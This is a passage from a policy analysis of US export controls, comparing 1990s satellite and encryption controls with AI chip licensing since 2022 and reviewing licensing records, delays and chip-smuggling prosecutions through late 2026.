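In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made Intelsat satellite crashed into a village near Xichang. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005) reports that American satellite makers shared technical information with Chinese engineers after this and two earlier failures, at the urging of launch insurers. US officials found that the companies had passed on rocket expertise without a license. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

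Congress responded by classifying all communications satellites as munitions and moving their licensing from Commerce to the State Department. The State Department then applied the change broadly, down to components. As Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free*, points out, the violations had mainly concerned the launch rocket, which the satellite's export license didn't cover in the first place. (ITAR stands for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for munitions.)

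The transfer took effect on March 15, 1999. Leung and colleagues write that the law helped weaken American makers of satellite components, whose share of the world market fell from 90 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 1999. But the new rules were in force for only the last nine and a half months of that period, so they can't have caused most of the decline. Components are also an unusual measure, since most published figures are for whole satellites.

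Those other figures disagree widely. In the trade magazine column *Common Ground*, Mowry (2000) counted contracts. SatNews (2009) quotes congressional testimony from the head of the Aerospace Industries Association on America's share of exports. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* and a 2007 government survey cited by Hoffner both looked at satellite manufacturing. Van Atta and colleagues built their own database of sales by prime contractors, the companies that deliver complete satellites.

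| Source | Measure | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leung and colleagues | Components | 90% (1995) | 56% (1999) |
| Mowry | Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| SatNews | Export market | about 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
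| 2007 survey, cited by Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Van Atta and colleagues | Sales by prime contractors | 68% (1995–1999) | 58% (2000–2006) |

Every row in the table has a decline, but its size depends heavily on the measure and the years. Revenue also lags behind sales, because companies record satellite revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Hoffner notes that much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department still controlled them. The supposedly good years under Commerce were therefore partly due to sales made under munitions rules. Contracts are a better measure because they respond at once, so Mowry's 38 percent is the most suggestive number in the table. However, it covers only seven months, and the share varies widely in a market with so few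 orders. Van Atta and colleagues put it at 37 percent in 2005 and 75 percent in 2006.

The decline has several other explanations. European manufacturers had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, longer-lasting satellites had created overcapacity, and the collapse of the dot-com boom hit American satellite companies hard. The State Department blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

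Accounts of customers lost to export controls need the same care. Canada's Telesat told an American manufacturer that it would stop buying because of the controls, but Van Atta and colleagues found no other major customer that had permanently moved away. The Space Review says Arabsat left Lockheed Martin, its traditional builder, because it feared export delays, but Van Atta and colleagues say Arabsat had never bought an American satellite.

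The loss also did not last, at least by this measure. By Hoffner's figures, the US share was 69 percent in 2013, before satellites came off the munitions list, although Reinsch had described the lost business as "permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The share might have been higher without the controls, but the recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had ruined the industry.

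The evidence of damage is stronger for delays and components. European and Japanese suppliers took a $50 million sale of electronic modules from one American company while it waited for permission to bid, according to CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002). In the 2007 survey, companies blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in foreign sales lost between 2003 and 2006. Those are estimates by companies that wanted the rules changed, but the sum is plausible, at about 17 percent of the industry's foreign sales.

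CSIS also stresses that the imported share of spacecraft and parts used in the United States rose from 19 percent in 1998 to 49 percent in 1999. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because export rules don't stop American buyers from choosing American suppliers, and a whole satellite delivered in 1999 would usually have been ordered before the transfer.

Lamb found few security benefits that outweighed the controls' costs, and Van Atta and colleagues thought the controls had probably spurred other governments to build up their own industries. In their *Final Report to Congress* (2012), the Departments of Defense and State concluded that two types of satellite didn't belong on the munitions list. The Commerce Department regained control over exports of commercial satellites in 2014, but the ban on selling them to China stayed.

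US satellite makers, like AI chip designers, sold an expensive civilian product with military uses and depended on foreign customers. But Europe already made comparable satellites and didn't regulate them as weapons, so customers could avoid US paperwork by buying there. A company that is denied Nvidia's best chips currently has no equally good alternative. The 1999 rules also covered sales to allies such as Canada, and most of the lost business in these accounts went to European companies. The satellite case is therefore more relevant to worldwide chip licensing than to a control aimed at China alone.

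### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the 1990s American companies could freely export only weak versions, typically with keys of 40 bits. Such a key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in less than 13 days. Every extra bit doubles the work, so trying every value of the 128-bit keys that companies could sell at home would have taken far too long. The government announced in 1999 that it would drop most of the limits, and it issued the new rules in January 2000.

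The encryption controls failed mainly because the mathematics was public, programmers outside the United States could write their own software, and anyone with an internet connection could copy a finished program. Leung and colleagues say that American companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to foreign competitors, and Lewis says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until the controls ended. Neither breaks down the losses, counts the foreign products, or says whether the limits delayed strong encryption in everyday software, which is probably what an intelligence agency would have cared about most.

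Encryption software is a poor match for AI chips, which are physical goods, and a much better one for published model weights, which can also be sent over the internet. But companies did make weakened encryption software for foreign customers, much as Nvidia made the H20 to fit under American limits. In both cases the government had to hope that the product would be good enough to keep customers and too weak to be dangerous.

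### How far the comparisons reach

Critics picked most of these cases because they went badly, so the failures among them don't show how often export controls fail. The accounts are also not independent. Lewis wrote the CSIS essay and directed the 2002 satellite commission, and Lamb cites Lewis's work on the harm to industry, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be from separate investigations.

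Mark Dallas, a professor at Union College, argues that Cold War companies did more of their research and production in-house and within one country, whereas today's technology companies develop products together across borders. A large market share may therefore give Washington less power than it once did, which is a reason for caution in drawing lessons from both CoCom's successes and its failures.

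The old cases can show that a particular problem, such as officials acting on an unchecked industry forecast, is real and worth looking for, but not how large the effect would be for AI chips. They also tend to make controls look worse than they were, because a lost sale usually leaves a record, while a weapon that a rival finished five years late, or never finished, may leave no record that outsiders can see.

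## The record of licensing decisions since 2022

The limits on AI chips have moved in both directions since October 2022, whereas the computer limits of the 1990s only rose. BIS tightened the chip limits in 2023, then published a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 and dropped it in May. In April 2025 it stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China, and within a year it agreed to consider sales of another with nearly seven times the processing performance. Some of these changes are fair evidence for critics who say licensing doesn't keep pace with the technology. Others came from officials changing their minds about what they wanted, which would have disrupted any system of control.

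### Chips designed to fit under the limits

BIS issued its first chip rule on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license for China only if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, reached both limits, with a performance of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of 600. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400. It later made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100. Neither chip needed a license, although the H800's TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the performance limit.

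In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a lower tier based partly on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 fell into this tier if their density was at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 if it was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 cutoff, and a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 that applied to chips in its range.

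The H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's TPP, so the new limits greatly reduced the training performance available to Chinese buyers. But its memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, was 4,000 gigabytes per second, higher than the H100's 3,350. TPP doesn't measure bandwidth, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained language model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces text. As companies used more of their computing power to run models, the H20 became more valuable than one would expect from its TPP.

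Nvidia took at most a few months to release each redesigned chip. BIS took a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and well over a year to restrict the H20. This is the best evidence that licensing by published threshold is too slow, because chip designers can see exactly which number to stay under.

### A worldwide scheme that BIS never enforced

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers. Buyers in 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. Most countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore, were in the middle tier.

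Each middle-tier country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H200s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (roughly 1,700 H200s) per buyer per year, did not count toward it. Data center companies that met security standards could qualify for much more. The rule also contained the control on model weights.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its *Annual Report to Congress* calls the scheme a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated American partners. Since BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether the allowances would have slowed diversion or merely sent customers elsewhere.

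The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS removed it in November 2026. During that time, the Commerce Department drafted and withdrew a replacement, according to *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg article on TTNews. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the second Trump administration's first 18 months.

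### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a share of revenue

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a license for China. The letter also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed, so officials had recognized that their TPP limits did not account for these features. They could act at once because they did not have to write a new threshold first.

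The ban lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume H20 sales and that US officials had assured it of prompt licenses, as Wccftech reported. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. The chip's specifications had not changed since April, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal with China over rare earth magnets.

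In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they had designed for China. The payment did not make the H20 less useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory. The administration's security argument was instead that Chinese developers who keep buying American chips will stay dependent on American technology.

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. BIS still lists the April ban among its achievements for 2025, without mentioning the July reversal.

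### The January 2026 rule on the H200

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

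Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both conditions, at 75 percent of the TPP limit and 74 percent of the bandwidth limit. The figures below come from the makers' published specifications, without sparsity.

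| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | License policy for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No license needed until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No license needed until April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

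BIS also names AMD's MI325X as a qualifying chip, and its TPP is within half a percent of the limit. Officials appear to have set the limit to fit products already on sale, since one based on how much computing power becomes dangerous would be unlikely to fall just above an existing chip.

A volume cap limits the total processing performance (TPP) of each product that a company may export to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped to American customers since the product's launch. A company that has sold one million units of a chip in the US may send up to 500,000 to China. The cap also removes the incentive to design chips specifically for China, as with the A800 and H20, because a chip with no American sales could not be exported there.

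Before export, a laboratory that is headquartered in the United States and has no financial stake in the deal must test the chips there. It may choose a sample from each batch to test. The measurements listed in the rule are processing performance, memory bandwidth, interconnect speed and memory capacity. A laboratory could therefore do everything required without looking for a security flaw, although BIS's press release describes the tests as checks on both performance and security.

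The testing requirement also forces chips from Taiwan to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government imposed a 25 percent tariff on their entry. Trump had said in December that the government would receive 25 percent of the revenue. The 2018 Act forbids charging for export licenses, and JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the tariff may be a way around this.

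The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and have the buyer explain how it will keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out computing power, it may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes models for anyone to download. Read literally, this condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. It's unclear whether BIS intended that.

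These conditions show that a license can require a company to investigate its customers and can restrict how a model is used. But BIS depends on Chinese data center operators to keep their promises, including a promise not to serve their own country's military. The agency says it will routinely check that the certifications are accurate, using any methods it considers appropriate.

### What BIS licensed and what reached China

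License applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the 2018 Act to publish records on AI chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China. BIS approved 879,868, about 26 percent, between December 2025 and May 2026. Applications for some of the other 2.5 million may still have been pending rather than refused.

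The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and doesn't bar exports by itself. The Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Even so, the Commerce Department was approving large sales to companies that the Pentagon was linking to China's military, or soon would.

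Far fewer chips reached users. On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Beijing began admitting limited numbers under its own import licenses. It required companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips.

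Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed round price of $25,000 per chip, the quarter's sales amounted to 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number BIS had approved.

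About 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet allowed them into the mainland. At the same assumed price, they would be worth $15 billion, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales that quarter. BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so the export that the US license covers had already taken place. By late 2026, the Chinese government was limiting H200 supplies to its own companies more tightly than BIS was, because it wanted them to depend less on American technology.

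### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Under the January rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Frankfurt or Singapore still faces a presumption of denial. Beijing, meanwhile, wants most of the chips kept off the mainland. These conflicting policies may help explain why so many of them ended up in Hong Kong.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that sales to such subsidiaries needed a license, which raised the question of whether earlier unlicensed sales had been legal. Suppose a distributor sold H200s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company in September 2025 without a license. In BIS's view, the distributor would have broken the law, because the agency had promised only not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements.

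The distributor could point out that, for the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had moved the old requirement from § 744.23 of the regulations to § 742.6. There it became part of the worldwide license requirement, which BIS then said it would not enforce. The clarification came about a year later.

BIS seems to have the better argument on substance, because the 2023 requirement was not new in 2025. The distributor's complaint about notice is reasonable, and it would matter most in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove that the violation was willful.

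The BIS guidance refers companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations rather than declaring an amnesty. It also allows bona fide data center operators to keep using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice". That permission would be largely unnecessary if all the earlier sales had been legal, because US rules forbid anyone to use or service goods that they know a seller exported illegally. An operator that relied on the permission would still face legal risk if BIS withdrew it.

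### Processing times, approval rates and backlogs

BIS's official averages cover all license applications, and AI chips account for a tiny share of them. The agency processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and expected the January rule to add 100 a year, or 0.3 percent. One application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so the overall average is a poor guide to AI chip licensing.

The official figures below for fiscal 2022 come from Shepardson's reporting for Reuters. The average for fiscal 2023 and an industry association's figure for allied countries come from TTNews, and the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from BIS's annual report. The survey results come from CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* and are based on answers from 31 technology exporters.

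| Period | Applications | Processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | All | About 40 days (average) |
| Fiscal 2022 | China | About 77 days (average) |
| Fiscal 2023 | All | 38 days (average) |
| 2024 | All | 60 days (average) |
| First half of 2025 | Chips for allies such as Canada and Japan | 76 days (average) |
| 2025 | All | 62 days (average) |
| Early 2026 | Survey: companies with China as a main market | 210 days (median) |
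| Early 2026 | Survey: other companies | 135 days (median) |

A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), blames the agency's current leadership for the rise in average processing time from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025. If BIS's figure for 2024 is right, 22 of those 24 extra days were added before that leadership took over. But the average includes only applications that BIS has finished processing, so a freeze can make companies wait much longer without raising the published average at first.

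The surveys do include pending applications, but both are small and went to groups with an interest in faster licensing. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, got 31 responses to its survey in July 2026. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 66 percent of companies had licenses pending for at least three months and 31 percent for one to two years. It also reports that 82 percent said their pending licenses covered goods with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. The respondents came from industries as varied as energy and healthcare, so their answers can't show that Chinese buyers have an equal substitute for an H200.

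Approval rates depend heavily on which applications are counted. BIS approved 85 percent of all applications in fiscal 2023. For China, it approved 69.9 percent in fiscal 2022, counting applications "returned without action" along with denials. Including returned applications lowers China's approval rate by 20 percentage points, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

In 2021 BIS decided on applications worth nearly $560 billion involving Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved $222 billion, or about 40 percent (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). BIS's current leadership emphasizes the number of licenses rather than their value. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 for Entity List companies, and BIS granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. That is much stricter treatment of listed companies, but the count excludes the approvals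 for Tencent and Alibaba because neither was on the Entity List.

### Slow procedures and changes of policy

Licensing causes some delay because several departments have to review each application and can disagree. But even a 90-day delay is short compared with the time a chip stays on the market. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023 and was still selling it to China in the autumn of 2026. Rewriting the thresholds has taken much longer than deciding on individual sales.

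The longest recent waits seem to have other causes. Soon after the Trump administration took office, licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause was still in effect in March 2025, according to TTNews. Kessler then insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China appeared to be stuck at the final approval stage, when the technical review is largely over, while staff waited for policy guidance from BIS's leaders.

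A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that closer control had not caused a backlog, and pointed instead to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. The shutdown must have slowed reviews. The fall in applications would explain why BIS made fewer decisions, but by itself it should have shortened the wait for each decision.

BIS seems to have handled H200 applications faster than others. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler pressed staff to speed up these approvals. If they are right, BIS's leaders could get quick decisions on the most sensitive chips while some companies waited more than a year for other licenses. Staff losses probably made the backlog worse, but they can't explain why H200 applications moved faster.

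Critics of licensing can fairly reply that it makes such reversals easy, since BIS can ban a chip by letter without publishing a rule, and case-by-case review gives wide discretion to whoever runs the agency. But this is not a reason to prefer voluntary cooperation with industry, which would leave officials with at least as much discretion.

BIS already had six advisory committees through which it regularly got technical advice from companies. Since 2025 it has reportedly cut most of its work with all of them except the one on emerging technology, and half of the respondents in Zheng's survey named the lack of meetings as a problem. The agency reports answering 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, 4,755 more than the year before. Some of the increase may have come from companies asking what had happened to their applications.

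## Smuggling, prosecutions and the capacity to enforce

License records cover only sales for which someone applied for a license. Other restricted chips have reached China without an application, and the evidence about them comes from criminal cases and estimates. Criminal cases supply names, dates and amounts, but only for people who were caught. Estimates are meant to cover the whole trade but are based on much less evidence.

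### The main prosecutions

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five federal cases with 14 defendants by the start of December 2026. The amounts below come from prosecutors, and most are still allegations.

| Case | When the exports allegedly took place | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, August 2025 | October 2022 to July 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | Two people arrested in 2025 |
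| Tampa, November 2025 | September 2023 to November 2025 | About $4 million; 400 A100 chips exported | At least one guilty plea |
| Houston, unsealed December 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | A businessman and his company pleaded guilty; two other men charged |
| New York (Super Micro), March 2026 | 2024 to 2025 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive; new charges in December |
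| Los Angeles (EarthMade), October 2026 | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | Owner arrested |

The Houston case is the best established of the large smuggling cases. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They had falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, so a good part of the $160 million may never have reached a buyer. Prosecutors charged two other men, who they say worked with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company.

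In Tampa, the Justice Department alleged that four people bought chips through a front company, Janford Realtor, that never handled any real estate. Law enforcement stopped two of the four planned exports, which involved ten supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200s. A Tampa man pleaded guilty in December 2026, as Axelbank reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (2026).

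The arrest of Greg Lui on October 1, 2026 involved much more money. Lui owns EarthMade Computer, a server business near Los Angeles. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) says prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the goods they move, so a bank or supplier that saw those payments would have had good reason to ask questions.

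Prosecutors reached Lui at least 21 months after the last alleged export. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) point out in *5G CATS*, a paper on tracking chips by radio, that investigators in such cases pieced the diversion together from shipping and payment records months or years later. A buyer can train several models in that time, and a conviction doesn't recover the chips.

Prison sentences so far may do little to deter smuggling. Violating the 2018 export control law carries up to 20 years in prison, but in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

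### The dummy servers

The Super Micro case is the largest and the most informative about inspections. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Steven Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use and then forward them to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

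The EarthMade case gives a rough idea of how many chips that is. In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or about 14,500 chips at eight per server. Super Micro's 2025 servers may have held newer and more expensive chips, which would make the number lower.

Prosecutors allege that one network moved thousands of chips in about three weeks. Even half that number would be hard to reconcile with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' argument that smugglers deliver only small, irregular batches. The chips may have gone to several buyers, though, and nobody has shown publicly what the buyers did with them.

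In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team checked the buyer's storage site and counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. That December, Sun and another broker allegedly relabeled some of the same replicas before a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations, and Sun allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

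Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), and has agreed to give prosecutors information and testimony. The plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme, but it doesn't settle what Liaw knew. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang is still at large.

If the account of the replicas is accurate, sending more inspectors to count boxes would not have helped, but switching on a few randomly chosen servers probably would have. If only one server in ten is fake, a random test of 30 servers has a 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, chance of missing every fake. If nearly all of them are fake, as prosecutors allege here, one or two tests are enough. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, similarly recommend that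 inspectors confirm that equipment works, check labels for signs of tampering, and verify the credentials of the people showing them around.

In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips ended up in China.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, was an Nvidia customer. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports on the Justice and Commerce departments' published outline of their investigation into the company. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents visited a site in Singapore with local police the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead.

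However, the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). Commerce then halted its inquiry (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, 2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". In its public statement, the Justice Department alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. In both accounts, the case moved to the Justice Department, so the dispute is mostly about why Commerce stopped.

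On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department announced a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). According to Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, the indictment connects Megaspeed with the Super Micro case and adds as a defendant the owner of a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems. These are also allegations, but if prosecutors prove them, the case would tie diverted chips to a military supplier, a connection the government usually asserts in general terms.

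Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after revelations of an affair raised national security concerns, according to ABC15's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* reports an allegation that the woman is a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by November 25. President Trump said he had not heard that Huang had done anything wrong. On November 30, the company announced a new compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board.

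Senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, and gave him until December 1 to answer. Huang was due to appear before House members that day and at a Senate hearing two days later. A group of senators had already written to Commerce on November 12 about smuggling, remote access and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

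BIS issued its remote access rule four days after the senators' letter. Besides limiting rented computing power, the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. BIS cited an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in those countries. A rule of that length was probably well advanced before the scandal broke, though the scandal may have sped up its release.

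### How many chips

Customs records don't accurately count smuggled chips, so estimates have to start from detected deals and assume how many others went undetected. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The top of that range is more than 20 times the bottom, so the estimate is better evidence that smuggling was substantial than of its exact scale.

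Later prosecutions provide some evidence about the lower end of the estimate. At $281,000 per eight-chip server, the $300 million in the EarthMade case comes to about 8,500 chips over 2023 and 2024, although some of them were gaming processors. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would hold about 71,000 chips, spread over 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of those servers went to China. If the allegations are broadly right, the lower estimate of 10,000 chips for all of 2024 looks too low. The cases don't show whether the upper estimate is right, because nobody knows what share of smugglers get caught.

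Press estimates usually give a value in dollars. One widely cited estimate, repeated by Rajaraman and colleagues, is that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At EarthMade's price of about $35,000 per chip, that is roughly 28,000 chips, or fewer if smugglers charged a large markup. Multiplying by four to get an annual figure would be risky because those months overlap heavily with the ban on Nvidia's H20, when Chinese companies had lost their main lawful source of Nvidia chips and may have been unusually eager for smuggled ones. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro indictment left during roughly the same period. Either they make up as much as half of the press estimate, or the estimate omits them and the total was higher.

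The news site The Information found at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. Those figures imply a total of more than $800 million but don't set an upper limit.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites a much larger estimate, from unnamed analysts, that more than a million "intentionally downgraded" Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. That figure is questionable and may well include lawful sales, because Nvidia could sell its downgraded chips to China openly for most of that time, and few buyers would have needed a gray market. The paper also mentions an allegation that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A foundry would have made those chips to order, so stopping that trade requires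 checking the foundry's customers.

BIS approved 879,868 chips for China in six months, about six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024. Far fewer were actually delivered, and smuggling at the $1 billion rate of mid-2025 would equal about 40 percent of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Smuggling on this scale matters for limiting China's computing power, but a single change in what BIS is willing to approve can matter more if Beijing lets the chips in.

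### What BIS has to work with

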